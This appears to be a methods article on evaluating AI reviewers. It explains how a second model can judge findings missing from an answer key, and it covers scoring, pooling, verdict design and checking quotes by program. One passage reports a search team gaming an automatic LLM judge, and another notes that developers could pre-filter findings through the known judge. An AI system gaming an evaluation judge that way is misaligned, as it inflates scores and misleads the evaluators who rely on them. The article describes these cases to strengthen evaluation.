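# Using a second AI model to judge findings that an answer key does not list

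## Why an answer key leaves real findings out

In many tests of AI models, a model reads a scientific paper, a piece of software or some other document and reports the errors it finds. Evaluators then score the report against an answer key, which lists the errors that the test's makers accept as correct answers. Such keys are rarely complete, so a model can report a real error that is not on the list. Evaluators increasingly use a second AI model, called the judge, to decide whether to credit such a finding.

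In a small example, the makers of a test put five errors into a published paper. These planted errors make up the whole answer key. A reviewer model reads the altered paper and reports eight findings, where a finding is one checkable assertion about the material, such as "table 2 does not add up". Matching means deciding whether a reported finding and an item on the key are the same error. Three of the eight findings match. The other five are unlisted findings, which match nothing on the key and may be true or false. The paper's authors will have made mistakes of their own, and the model may well have found some of them. It may also have invented a discrepancy.

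Recall, the share of the errors on the key that the reviewer found, is three of five, or 60%. Precision, the share of reported findings that are correct, can't be calculated from the key alone. It could be anywhere from three in eight, or 37.5%, if all five unlisted findings are false, to 100% if they are all true. The false-finding rate, the share of reported findings that are false, is therefore between zero and 62.5%.

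Two further rates, sensitivity and specificity, describe the judge rather than the reviewer. Sensitivity is the share of truly valid findings that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of truly false findings that it rejects. Suppose an expert establishes that three of the five unlisted findings are valid and two are false. If the judge accepts two of the three valid findings and rejects both false ones, its sensitivity is 67% and its specificity is 100%. The reviewer's real precision is six in eight, or 75%, but calculated from the judge's rulings, it is five in eight. Evaluators who know the judge's two rates can correct for some of this error.

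### Count them as false, ignore them, or adjudicate

Evaluators can count the five leftover findings as false, ignore them and publish only recall, or adjudicate them by having the judge rule each one valid, false or undecidable. Suppose again that three are valid and two are false, and that this time the judge gets all five right.

| Treatment of the five unlisted findings | Precision | Recall on the planted errors |
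|---|---|---|
| Count all as false | 3/8 = 37.5% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Ignore | not reported | 3/5 = 60% |
| Adjudicate | 6/8 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |

Confirming findings outside the key does not change recall, which depends only on matches to the key. Adding the three newly confirmed errors to the key would inflate recall to six in eight. With *m* matches on a key of *k* errors, adding *v* confirmed findings turns *m/k* into *(m + v)/(k + v)*, which can never be lower, because every added error is one the reviewer found. The natural errors it missed remain uncounted. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, reports how often a reviewer detects the one known defect in each of its 174 examples, and separately reports a usefulness rate over all comments, which gives credit for valid suggestions outside the key.

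Counting unlisted findings as false also limits the precision a reviewer can achieve. If the key lists *k* errors and each earns credit once, a reviewer that reports *n* findings cannot score above *k/n*. With five errors on the key and eight findings, the limit is 5/8, even if the reviewer found every planted error and its other three findings were correct.

*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) used this strict scoring to test whether review by a different model catches errors that review by the same model misses. The study ran 900 review sessions on 30 artifacts (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, 150 in all. The errors came from Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026). One is a business-day calculator that skips Sundays but counts Saturdays as working days. A program gave each finding points for naming the right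 line, sharing keywords with the key's description and naming the right type of error. A finding with at least two points counted as a match. Every other finding counted as a false positive, including, according to the appendix, correct reports of defects that were already in the artifact.

The measured precision is low. In *Cross-Context Review*, the best-scoring of four review methods produced an average of 4.5 findings per artifact, of which 1.4 matched the key and 3.1 counted as false. Across the ten conditions of the later study, precision ranged from 21.0% to 35.1%. About two-thirds or more of the reported findings therefore count as false, but no one knows how many are actually wrong. A language model wrote the artifacts, and the key lists only the errors inserted on purpose. Song concedes that some of the false positives may be real defects and that no one checked them by hand. Reviewers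 from other model lines labelled 54.7% of their supposed false positives major or critical, compared with 70.0% of their matched findings, so most were not trivial by the reviewers' own ratings.

Matching failures may also account for some of the unmatched findings. The artifacts and the key are in Korean, but in the first run, 20 of the 30 reviews by the same model in a fresh session were in English. A keyword comparison can easily miss a correct finding written in a different language from the key.

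Strict scoring costs little to run, anyone can repeat it, and it doesn't depend on a second model's opinion. But even when every condition reviews the same artifacts, it can lower the precision of better reviewers more if they find more of the real defects missing from the answer key. GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer in the study, found 38.4% of the planted errors at a precision of 28.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightest, found 20.0% at a precision of 35.1%. Strict scores can't show whether Gemini 2.5 Flash was more careful or GPT-5.4 reported more real defects that nobody had planted.

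Other evaluators leave precision out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many each system caught. One configuration of GPT-5.5 caught 66 and made 704 findings in total. Litvak says it is unknown whether the comments are correct, because the original papers have other issues that no one assessed. If every finding that didn't match a planted error were counted as wrong, that system's precision would be 9.4%, and even catching all 100 errors in 704 findings would have raised it only to 14.2%. The commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 30 errors, the fewest of any system, but would have had the highest precision, 24%, because it made only 125 findings.

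So recall alone avoids an absurd ranking, but it rewards padding, since a model that flags every sentence will catch every listed error. *FLAWS* (2025), another test with errors inserted into papers, limits padding by allowing at most ten excerpts per answer, none longer than the excerpt that contains the known error. The other nine excerpts still go unexamined, and their quality matters to the people who use these tools. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues report that their best configuration caught 71.6% of injected errors. They also put their reviewer on the public web and collected feedback on 1,360 reviews. Users liked more comments than they disliked, by 1.44 to 1, but the complaints were mostly about false positives and nitpicks, which recall does not measure.

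The remaining option is to have a second model judge the findings that the answer key does not list. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares AI comments on code changes with those left by human reviewers, and a judge model labels each AI comment confirmed, plausible or fabricated. The "plausible" label covers factually correct comments that no human reviewer made, and it carries no penalty.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) ran AI reviewers on 30 recent papers with no planted errors. The answer key for these papers is empty, so strict scoring would count every flag as false. Instead, panels of models, helped by computer checks of equations and numbers, sorted the flags into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases. Leaving aside two small open-weights reviewers, every system had a false-positive rate below 9% on the astrophysics papers, and six of nine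 were below 10% on the machine-learning papers. For the leading systems together, 3% of flags about general issues were false, compared with 30% of mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

These rates are very different from Song's two-thirds, though the materials and reviewers differ too much for a direct comparison. The rates also depend on the judges. Ambiguous flags count in the total but not as false, which favours the reviewers. The study's human check covered only one paper, and only the matching of planted errors.

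### What people find when they look

A few groups have gone through supposed false positives by hand. One such check appears in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), a study designed to test whether models judge their own answers leniently. Selvam and Ghosh took questions with source passages and changed one fact in the passages. For instance, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%. Models answered the questions from the altered passages. Three models then checked each answer against the original passages, with instructions to flag any factual error.

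The automatic scoring was narrower than those instructions. It recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted falsehood, which made that falsehood the only entry in the answer key. When a checking model flagged an answer that had avoided the falsehood, the scoring counted a false positive. The main analysis has 209 of these. A human adjudicator reviewed 25 apparent false positives and confirmed none as a false alarm. In 22, the model had flagged a real error of another kind. Two were labelling mistakes, where the answer had adopted the planted claim, and one was unclear.

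One of the 22 concerns a question about how recent changes at the SEC, the American securities regulator, had affected the reporting of leases. The answer avoided the planted claim about the SEC, but said that recent changes had moved leases onto the balance sheet and cited the accounting standard ASC 842. The source passages attribute that standard to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, and none of them connects it to the SEC, so the checking model was right even though it was scored as wrong.

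The audit found no false alarms in 25 cases, but the true rate could still be about 12%, or one in eight, even if the sample had been random. This upper limit is the rate *p* at which *n* independent random cases would have a 5% chance of containing no false alarms, so *(1 − p)ⁿ* = 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three, and 3/25 is 12%.

Selvam and Ghosh's sample was not random. They drew up to 12 cases from each combination of answer type and outcome, to understand the mechanism rather than estimate a rate. Answers that refused or pleaded insufficient evidence make up 130 of the 209 apparent false positives but only 8 of the 25 reviewed, while off-task or unusable answers make up 25 of the 209 and 10 of those reviewed. One person judged the cases, using a strict standard of what the sources support. Selvam and Ghosh acknowledge that a narrower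 reading would class some of the flags on refusals as artifacts of the set-up rather than errors, though still not as false alarms. The audit shows that a false-positive column can consist almost entirely of correct findings, but not how often that happens.

Elsewhere the mix looks different. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that extracts limitations which a paper's authors did not admit, and scores it against limitations raised by reviewers and later citing papers. Its authors classified 100 outputs that had matched nothing:

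- 40 were correct but more specific than the key, such as a complaint about one missing ablation (a test that removes part of a system) where the key complained about ablations in general.
- 27 were genuine limitations that no reviewer or citing paper had mentioned.
- 20 repeated something that the paper already acknowledged.
- 13 were wrong, some with invented numbers.

The researchers were judging their own system, and they say bias is most likely in the group of 27. Excluding all 27 still leaves 40 findings that failed because of their wording, not because they were false. The 20 repeats are true statements about the paper but wrong answers to the question, so the judge needs to be told whether to assess a finding's truth or whether it answers the question.

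The share of real findings was lower in a cancer registry test. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to pick out pathology reports that the registry must record. The researchers read 30 of its false positives and found that nine contained reportable findings. The sample is small and they call this reading qualitative, but the lower share makes sense. Every report in that test carried a label, which a specialist had assigned for two-thirds of the sample, so each false positive contradicted an earlier decision. In the basketball and SEC examples, no one had made any decision about the rest of the answer. An unlisted finding is probably more likely to be real where the key covers little of the material, and a key of five planted errors covers very little of a paper.

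### The same gap in search-engine testing

Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, met this problem long before language models. Their test collections consist of documents, queries, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to which query. Nobody can read a whole collection for every query, so organisers use pooling, in which human assessors judge only the top-ranked documents from each participating system. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025) is a collection built at TREC, a long-running American evaluation conference. In the first rounds that produced it, an ordinary system contributed its top 50 documents per query and a baseline system its top 25.

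A search engine built after the judging is done will return documents that no one has judged. According to Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, the usual remedy is to treat every unjudged document as irrelevant. This puts the new engine at a disadvantage, and it may score worse the more original its results are. Some evaluators omit the unjudged documents instead, but that does not compare old and new systems fairly either. These two methods are equivalent to the strict and ignoring treatments, respectively.

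Gienapp and colleagues artificially shrank the pools and found that the irrelevance assumption distorted system rankings most when only a few systems had contributed to the pool. The distortion decreased as the pool grew. A key of planted errors has a more serious gap than a small pool, because the pool at least contains what some systems found, while the key by construction lists none of the document's natural errors.

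Several groups have proposed using language models to fill the gaps or replace the assessors altogether. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that a model's label is not a gold standard. Grading documents for relevance is the same task as ranking them in a search engine, so the model's grades are one more system's output. In the TREC 2024 data they examine, the competing systems' rankings under an automatic judge called UMBRELA agreed closely with their rankings under human assessors. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.89 overall but 0.51 among the top 20 systems.

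One team had exploited the weakness on purpose. It pooled results from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them much as an automatic judge would, and submitted the documents in order of grade. Its entry ranked 5th under the automatic judge and 28th under human assessors. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every competitor doing something similar by re-ordering all the submissions according to UMBRELA's grades. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA as the judge, while the same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under human judgments. Only 27 queries had human judgments, so some of the reshuffling near the top may be noise, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge, but the gap in scores is harder to attribute to chance.

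Two later proposals keep the model but add human labels. Models tend to be too generous or too strict, so *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Sakai and colleagues, 2024) sends people the documents on which the model is least certain and uses their answers to correct its judgments of the rest. Gienapp and colleagues train a small classifier for each query on one assessor's judgments. About 128 judgments per query were enough for the classifier to do better than assuming that every unjudged document is irrelevant.

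The objection applies only in part when the model judges errors instead of search results. Clarke and Dietz hold that only people can settle relevance, because it depends on what a person finds useful. Whether table 2 adds up is a matter of arithmetic, so anyone can check a model's ruling on it. A finding such as "the sample is too small" is closer to a judgment of relevance, and experts will disagree about it. The circularity remains a problem for errors, because a developer who knows which model will act as judge can run it beforehand and submit only the findings it accepts. Measured precision then rises, and findings the judge accepts by mistake contribute to the increase.

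## How to set up the second judge, step by step

Evaluators first split the tested model's report into findings, remove duplicates and hedged remarks, and match the rest against the answer key. Only the findings that don't match go to the judge. Evaluators must also decide what information to give the judge, which verdicts to allow, how to handle uncertain verdicts, and what to record. Any of these choices can change the published false-finding rate, so it's best to make them before seeing results.

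Zubeldia and colleagues provide a detailed example to follow. They tested twelve AI reviewers, including their own, SKEPTHICAL, on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The reviewers read four versions of each paper: three altered copies with planted errors and one clean copy, the paper as its authors posted it. The altered copies measure how many planted errors a reviewer catches, and the clean copies how often it raises a false alarm.

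### Split the report into single findings

Each claim in a review should become a separate finding. Reviews are usually written as prose, and one sentence can contain several claims. For example, a review might say, "Table 2 does not add up, and the abstract gives a different sample size from the methods section." If the claim about the table is true and the claim about the sample size is false, no single verdict on the sentence is correct.

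Zubeldia and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to pick out the flags in each review of a clean copy and sort them into four types: citations, mathematics, numerics and general issues. How a model splits the text affects the false-finding rate. If two of eight findings are false, the rate is 25%. If the model splits one of those false findings into three, four of ten are false and the rate is 40%, even though the review is unchanged. The same model with the same prompt should split every system's reports, and someone should read a sample of the results.

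Evaluators can avoid having to split the output into findings by asking the tested model for a list. Liu and Böhme (2026) did this in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* with CREED, a prompt that directs a model to look for security flaws in a single function. Each entry describes one potential flaw, its root cause and the conditions under which an attacker could exploit it. Those conditions belong in the finding, because "this crashes if the caller passes an empty pointer" is a different claim from "this crashes". However, requiring a format changes the system under test, and evaluators can't impose one on a closed product.

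### Remove duplicates and hedged remarks

Duplicate findings should be removed before matching against the answer key. Otherwise, when a reviewer reports the same planted error twice, one copy may match the key while the other goes to the judge as an unlisted finding. The judge will correctly call it valid, and the reviewer will get credit twice. A workable test is whether one correction to the document would resolve both findings.

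Liu and Böhme counted 8 duplicates among CREED's 310 findings, less than 3%, but each list of findings came from a single call to one model. Systems that pool several models' reports probably produce more duplicates. SKEPTHICAL has Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list issues separately, then uses GPT-5.1 to merge the lists, so that no Anthropic or Google model controls the merge.

Hedged remarks, such as "The authors may wish to double-check table 2", are harder to handle because they don't assert anything that a judge could rule on. Zubeldia and colleagues told their splitter to keep only clear flags and leave out low-confidence points and matters of interpretation. That is sensible, but it lets systems hedge without penalty. On the altered copies, the judges looking for planted errors read the whole review, so a hedged remark could count as a detection, but the same remark could never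 count as a false positive on the clean copies. If evaluators publish how many remarks they removed from each system's reports, readers can see whether a low false-positive rate might come from caution rather than accuracy.

### Match what remains against the key

Current models are good at matching findings to known vulnerabilities. Liu and Böhme had GPT-5.4 compare findings from CREED and four other methods with the official description, the fix and the programmers' note on the fix for each of 50 known vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students in security then labelled 50 of the findings without seeing the model's verdicts. The students agreed with each other on all 50, and the model's verdicts matched their labels on 48.

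Both of the judge's errors were missed matches. The researchers also checked every match it had accepted across the study and found only one mistake. Missed matches lower recall. CREED's published recall is 39 of 50 vulnerabilities, or 78%, but two of the 11 apparent misses were correct findings that the judge had rejected, so the true figure is 41, or 82%. A missed match lowers precision less if adjudication follows, because the finding goes to the second judge as unlisted and should be ruled valid.

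The question you ask the judge matters too. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring AI comments on code. Four senior developers recorded which comments in a sample identified a defect on the answer key, and three judge models then assessed the same comments in two ways. Agreement with the developers was measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large differences more than small ones. The judges scored 0.67 to 0.73 when asked whether a comment identified a particular listed defect, and 0.55 to 0.60 when asked to rate the comment's quality. Two measures of overlapping wording scored 0.21 and 0.27.

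Some of that gap is expected because the developers recorded hits, and a judge asked about quality instead was answering a different question. This is also a good reason to ask the judge about exactly what the published score is supposed to measure.

### Send the remainder to the right kind of judge

For an unlisted finding, the judge has to work out from the source whether the claim is true. This is the tested model's task without the search. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, judges agreed with one another far less often on this task than on matching findings to the answer key. So a judge's good record at matching is weak evidence that it will judge unlisted findings well.

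Liu and Böhme used a model for matching but adjudicated by hand. They inspected the finding that CREED listed first for each of the 50 functions. Of these, 23 matched the known vulnerability. Another 14 were real vulnerabilities that the key didn't contain, 11 of them already patched, and 13 were false. Precision on these first findings was 74%, compared with 46% under strict scoring.

Zubeldia and colleagues adjudicated only the flags on clean copies. Clean copies contain no planted errors, so no flags have to be matched to the answer key and no planted error can reach the judge by mistake. This approach requires one more review of every paper. Evaluators who have only altered copies can adjudicate the flags that match no planted error, but the judge should then read the altered text, because a planted error can create new contradictions elsewhere in the paper.

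The four types of flag went to different checkers:

| Type of flag | How Zubeldia and colleagues checked it |
|---|---|
| Citations | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ruled with the cited papers attached; Gemini 3.1 Pro broke ties |
| Numerics | GPT-4.1 turned the flag into a calculation, a separate GPT-4.1 call confirmed that the numbers appear in the paper, and a Python program ran the calculation |
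| Mathematics | SKEPTHICAL's mathematics module ran computer algebra and checked units |
| General issues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled as a panel with the full paper attached |

Sorting the findings makes sense because different types need different evidence. Rereading a paper can't establish what its sources contain, and a calculator is better than a panel at adding up a column of numbers.

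Apart from the two small open-weights reviewers, only GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had false-positive rates above 10%. This happened on the machine-learning papers, when each worked from a prompt of almost 6,000 words, and their rates ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%.

These totals depend heavily on which kinds of errors a reviewer flags. Mathematics flags were false far more often than general ones and produced half of all false positives, so a reviewer that avoids mathematics will look reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate on the astrophysics papers, 1.0%, with a one-sentence prompt. With that prompt, the models raised almost no mathematical or numerical flags, and Claude caught only 37% of the planted errors, compared with 53% with the long prompt.

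The false-positive rate can rise even when a reviewer produces fewer false positives. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 produced 12 false positives with the short prompt and 9 with the long one. But its total flags fell from 131 to 69, mainly because it raised fewer general ones, so the rate rose from 9.2% to 13.0%. Evaluators should publish counts for each type of flag along with the overall rate.

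Another problem with the mathematics figures is that the module that checked these flags is part of SKEPTHICAL, one of the twelve systems under test. When SKEPTHICAL reviews a paper, one model copies out the important equations and plans how to test them, a model from another developer checks the copy, and the algebra software runs the test. If this chain misreads an equation during the review, it may misread it the same way during adjudication and confirm its own mistake. It might also reject correct flags from other reviewers because it can't turn them into code.

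Some evidence suggests that the mathematics module misses real errors. SKEPTHICAL's reviews caught 31 of the planted mathematics errors in the astrophysics papers, but the module's own section identified only 7 of them. Models reading the whole paper caught most of the others. This doesn't directly test the module as a judge, because in adjudication a flag already points to the suspect equation. Still, the module judged 30% of the mathematics flags false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Some of those verdicts may be wrong, and no one checked them by hand.

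SKEPTHICAL's false-positive rates were 2.8% in astrophysics (3 of 106 flags) and 4.0% in machine learning (4 of 99), so correcting a few wrong confirmations would double either rate. Anyone copying this design should use a mathematics checker that isn't part of any tested system, or have a person recheck a sample of the mathematics flags.

### Run a test when the finding predicts a result

The Python check on numerical flags has an advantage over a panel because anyone can rerun it and get the same answer. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) based an entire evaluation, c-CRAB, on this principle in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*. They started with comments that human reviewers had left on proposed code changes. A model turned each suitable comment into a test that the original code fails and the corrected code passes. To score an AI reviewer, they gave its comments to a coding agent, let the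 agent revise the code, and ran the tests instead of having a judge rate the comments.

One case shows how running a test can give a different result from asking a model. A programmer had limited a text field to 200 characters. The human reviewer warned that users would run out of space and asked for a field type without a limit. Claude Code flagged the same problem but suggested raising the limit to 400 or documenting it. A judge model classified the two comments as the same concern, but the code revised on Claude Code's advice failed the test because the test checked for the unlimited field type.

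Zhang and colleagues count this as a success for testing, because the judge overlooked the weaker fix. Whether they are right depends on what the evaluation is for. If it is meant to measure whether a reviewer finds errors, the judge gave the better answer, because Claude Code did find the defect. The test measured whether the advice led to one particular repair.

Of the 234 tests, 192 (82%) inspect the text of the code instead of running it, so they can reject a good repair that a programmer wrote differently. Two of the researchers compared 50 tests with the original comments and agreed on 84% of them. They attributed the disagreements to tests that covered only part of a comment or required a specific implementation.

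c-CRAB also has tests only for problems that human reviewers raised. It therefore replaces matching and leaves unlisted findings unexamined. The four AI tools passed between 20% and 32% of the tests, but when two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments, they judged 77 of them useful. Many useful comments evidently concerned things that the human reviewers hadn't mentioned.

Evaluators can still use tests to judge a finding by writing the test from the finding itself. In another c-CRAB example, Codex produced a finding that a function in a chatbot library would crash on certain malformed inputs, such as a list containing only the number 1, instead of returning "false". An evaluator can run the function on that input, and a crash confirms the finding. If the function doesn't crash, that is weaker evidence against the finding, because the test may not have reproduced the right conditions.

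A test is the better choice when a finding predicts something observable, such as a crash or a wrong total. A judge is needed when the finding depends on interpretation, for example that a conclusion claims more than the results support. The weak point of a test is the translation from words into code, because a program can run correctly and still add up the wrong column. Zubeldia and colleagues' extra GPT-4.1 call would catch an invented number, but it might not catch a real number from the wrong row.

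### Decide what the judge sees

The judge needs the finding and enough of the source to refute it. In 10 of the 13 false findings in Liu and Böhme's hand check, CREED had correctly described what would make the function unsafe, but code elsewhere in the program prevented it from happening. A judge that saw only the function would probably have accepted all ten. For a scientific paper, the judge needs the appendices and, for findings about citations, the cited works.

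The judge should not see the tested model's name, since it may favour its own developer's models. Evaluators should also remove headings or signatures that identify the model, along with severity ratings and other judges' verdicts. Shah, Kakade and Patel, in the study below, describe earlier work in which judges who saw previous scores moved their own scores towards them, even when told to ignore them.

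There is good reason not to show the judge the answer key, even as background. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied judges that had an incomplete record to consult. The judges checked answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. They always received the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents. In some conditions they also received a line from a record of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted half the entries. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations with missing entries each judge caught.

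| Judge | Documents only | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even when the line was literally true and stated only that no replacement was recorded. Adding a warning brought three of the judges back to about their original level, but it also brought back false alarms. With the record but no warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to none of 48 older standards that were still in force. With the warning, it objected to eight, the same number as with no record.

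An answer key of planted errors is also an incomplete record. If the judge sees the key, it may treat a finding's absence from the list as evidence that the finding is false. Shah and colleagues didn't test answer keys, and it was somewhat reasonable for their judges to trust what looked like an official lookup. But the judge doesn't need the key to adjudicate, so leaving it out does no harm. Matching findings against the key should be a separate call to the model.

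### Fix the verdicts and the reasons

Besides valid and false, the judge needs a third verdict, like the "ambiguous" that Zubeldia and colleagues allowed. A judge that must answer yes or no will guess when the source doesn't settle the question, and those guesses will look like its other verdicts. The third verdict needs a narrow definition, or the judge may use it for any difficult finding. "Undecidable" should mean that the source lacks the information to settle the finding, not that a check failed to run. SKEPTHICAL's mathematics module, for instance, records an inconclusive result separately from an error or a skipped test.

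Evaluators also have to decide in advance how to handle findings that are true but trivial. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute their panel's low agreement partly to the difficulty of telling a real but minor issue from a spurious one. The simplest solution is to have the judge base its verdict only on whether the finding is true and record the finding's importance in a separate field.

How undecidable findings are counted can change the false-finding rate considerably. Suppose a judge rules on 100 findings and calls 72 valid, 8 false and 20 undecidable. The rate is 8% if it is calculated over all findings, as Zubeldia and colleagues do, and 10% if it is calculated over only the findings the judge could decide. It would be 28% if all the undecidable findings were in fact false. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate the rate they prefer.

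The judge should give a verdict and choose a reason for it from a fixed list. Shah and colleagues gave their judges six: replaced, not yet published, not applicable, content error, unsupported and other. A judge got credit for catching an outdated citation only if it gave "replaced" as the reason.

This made a large difference on correct answers. When an answer properly cited the newer standard, Claude raised some objection in 19 of 48 cases, Gemini in 22 and Gemma in 19, but none of the three objected that the standard was out of date or not yet published. If the researchers had counted every objection, three of the four judges would have appeared to raise false alarms about outdated standards on roughly 40% of these answers.

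Checking the judge's reasons also helps identify verdicts that were right by luck. In a pilot, Gemini saw only the citation, without either document. It objected to all 24 outdated citations but gave the right reason for only 11. When the judges had both documents, requiring the right reason hardly changed the number of catches, so this check matters most when the judge has little evidence. A list of reasons would also have helped Selvam and Ghosh separate correct flags about other errors from false alarms.

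For findings about scientific papers, a list could look like this:

| Verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|
| Valid | The numbers do not reconcile; two passages contradict each other; the cited work does not back the claim; the method or derivation is wrong; other |
| False | The finding misreads the source; another passage resolves the problem; the finding relies on a mistaken fact or rule; other |
| Undecidable | The answer requires data outside the source; the wording allows two readings; specialists could reasonably disagree; other |

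A small trial run will show whether the list of reasons is missing something. Shah and colleagues' original list had no reason for a conflict between the record and the documents, and Gemini passed 23 of the 24 citations with missing entries without comment. When the researchers added one, Gemini used it 14 times, and its silent passes fell to 10. The other three judges used it five times between them. The researchers added this reason late, as an exploratory test, and tried only one wording, but the result suggests that a judge sometimes passes a citation silently because the list has no suitable reason to choose.

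### Escalate split and unsure cases

In the matching step, Zubeldia and colleagues ran a second review whenever the panel split two to one or had low confidence in its verdict. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the full paper, which the panel had not had in the first round. 34.9% of decisions got a second review, mostly because of low confidence rather than disagreement. The review confirmed the original majority 92.3% of the time and reversed only 2.7% of all decisions.

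That is a lot of rechecking for few changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also been on the panel, so its second verdict wasn't an independent opinion. Adjudication is likely to produce more disagreement than matching, and it makes more sense to settle those disagreements with a person or with a judge that hasn't ruled yet, as Zubeldia and colleagues did for citations. When Zheng and colleagues built their answer key, two developers checked each entry separately. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and the three discussed the case until they agreed.

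Zheng and colleagues also ran their model three times on each task and discarded any task on which the results differed. That works for building a key, because test makers can choose what to include. In adjudication, discarding split findings would remove the hardest ones, and the published rate would describe only the easy ones. Findings still split after escalation should count as undecidable and stay in the total.

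Cost is rarely a reason to skimp on this step. Zubeldia and colleagues spent about $43 adjudicating the flags on the clean copies of the astrophysics papers (8% of their spending on that set) and $23 on those of the machine-learning papers (6%). Running the reviewers cost several times more. People's time is scarcer and is best spent on the split cases, plus a random sample of the unanimous ones, because judges can agree by all making the same mistake.

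### Log every verdict

The log should contain the exact finding, the version of the source, the prompt, the model version, and the judge's raw reply, verdict, reason, evidence and confidence. For a panel, it should also contain each judge's vote as well as the majority verdict. Zubeldia and colleagues saved each judge's vote during matching, so they could recalculate every system's detection rate with any one judge removed, without calling a model again.

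Saving the raw replies lets evaluators catch errors in their scoring program. Shah and colleagues rescored every reply from its original text and confirmed that all the stored scores were right. They counted a reply that the program couldn't read as a miss on a faulty answer and a false alarm on a correct one. That rule can't be used in adjudication, where nobody knows the right answer, so evaluators should retry after an unreadable reply and, if the retry also fails, record that the check failed.

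Repeating part of the run shows how stable the verdicts are. In Shah and colleagues' pilot, a second run of 72 prompts changed 30 replies but only one catch. Reruns are possible only while the model is available. Zubeldia and colleagues expect providers to withdraw the model versions used in their study. After that, the log will be the only way to check what the judges decided.

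## Requiring an exact quote and checking it by program

A judge can misread a document or make up a passage that the document doesn't contain. Evaluators can easily catch made-up passages by requiring the judge to support every verdict with an exact, continuous quote from the source, and having a program search the source for that quote. The search doesn't rely on any model's opinion, and anyone who has the source can repeat it.

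Suppose a tested model reports that table 2 does not add up. The judge rules the finding false and quotes a footnote, "Percentages may not sum to 100 because of rounding". A program then searches the paper for that exact text. If it finds no match, the verdict has lost its only evidence. A match lets a reader go straight to the footnote, but it shows only that the footnote exists, not that it proves the verdict.

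### The check as an algorithm

1. In both the quote and the source, convert curly quotation marks and long dashes to their plain forms, reduce every run of spaces and line breaks to one space, and remove markup such as the asterisks that make text bold.
2. Reject the quote if it is shorter than a set minimum.
3. Search for the quote as one continuous span in the passage that the judge cited, and record where it starts.
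4. If the search fails, drop the quote. If the verdict now lacks the evidence it needs, withdraw or downgrade the verdict.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, used a version of this check on 300 real-world claims. Models in two roles proposed findings for or against each claim and quoted passages from a prepared packet of evidence. Code checked the quotes after the models had replied, so no model could override the check. A quote passed only if it had at least two words and eight characters and appeared as one continuous span in the cited passage, after the code standardized quotation marks, dashes and whitespace. A model in a third role, the auditor, then decided what the valid quotes established, and it never received findings that had none.

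A quote must have at least two words and eight characters, because a quote of "the" would match almost any document. This minimum is still low, since "in which" meets it. In SKEPTHICAL, Zubeldia and colleagues require the models that extract numerical statements to quote at least eight consecutive words. That is reasonable for prose but too long for many table cells and headings. Even the lower minimum rejects "n = 412", which has seven characters, so the judge would have to include some of the surrounding sentence.

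The program and the judge should work from the same text. Software that extracts text from a PDF can split a word at a line break or run two columns together. A judge that reads the page as an image will quote the words as printed, so the program may not find an accurate quote in the extracted text. It's easiest to extract the text once, correct the obvious errors, and give that version to both.

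Normalising can also remove characters that carry meaning. An asterisk may mark a statistically significant result, and the spaces at the start of a line of Python code affect what the code does. If a finding concerns a missing minus sign or wrong indentation, the program should search the original text. It should never ignore differences in digits or words.

Evaluators should test the program before relying on it. They can change one digit or one word in each of several genuine quotes and confirm that the program rejects them all. They should also change only the formatting of other genuine quotes and confirm that the program accepts them. A checker that never reports a failure may be broken. In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) describe such a fault in a different check. When they moved their Russian test pipeline to English, a list of banned words stayed in Russian.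 It matched nothing in the English text, so the program reported a pass.

### How strict matching inflates the number of invented quotes

TenetBench tests whether AI models will help professionals break their codes of ethics, for example by drafting a document that a notary's code forbids. A judge reads each answer and decides whether it conflicts with a particular clause of the code. The judge's quotes therefore come from the tested model's answer rather than from a source document, but the search works the same way.

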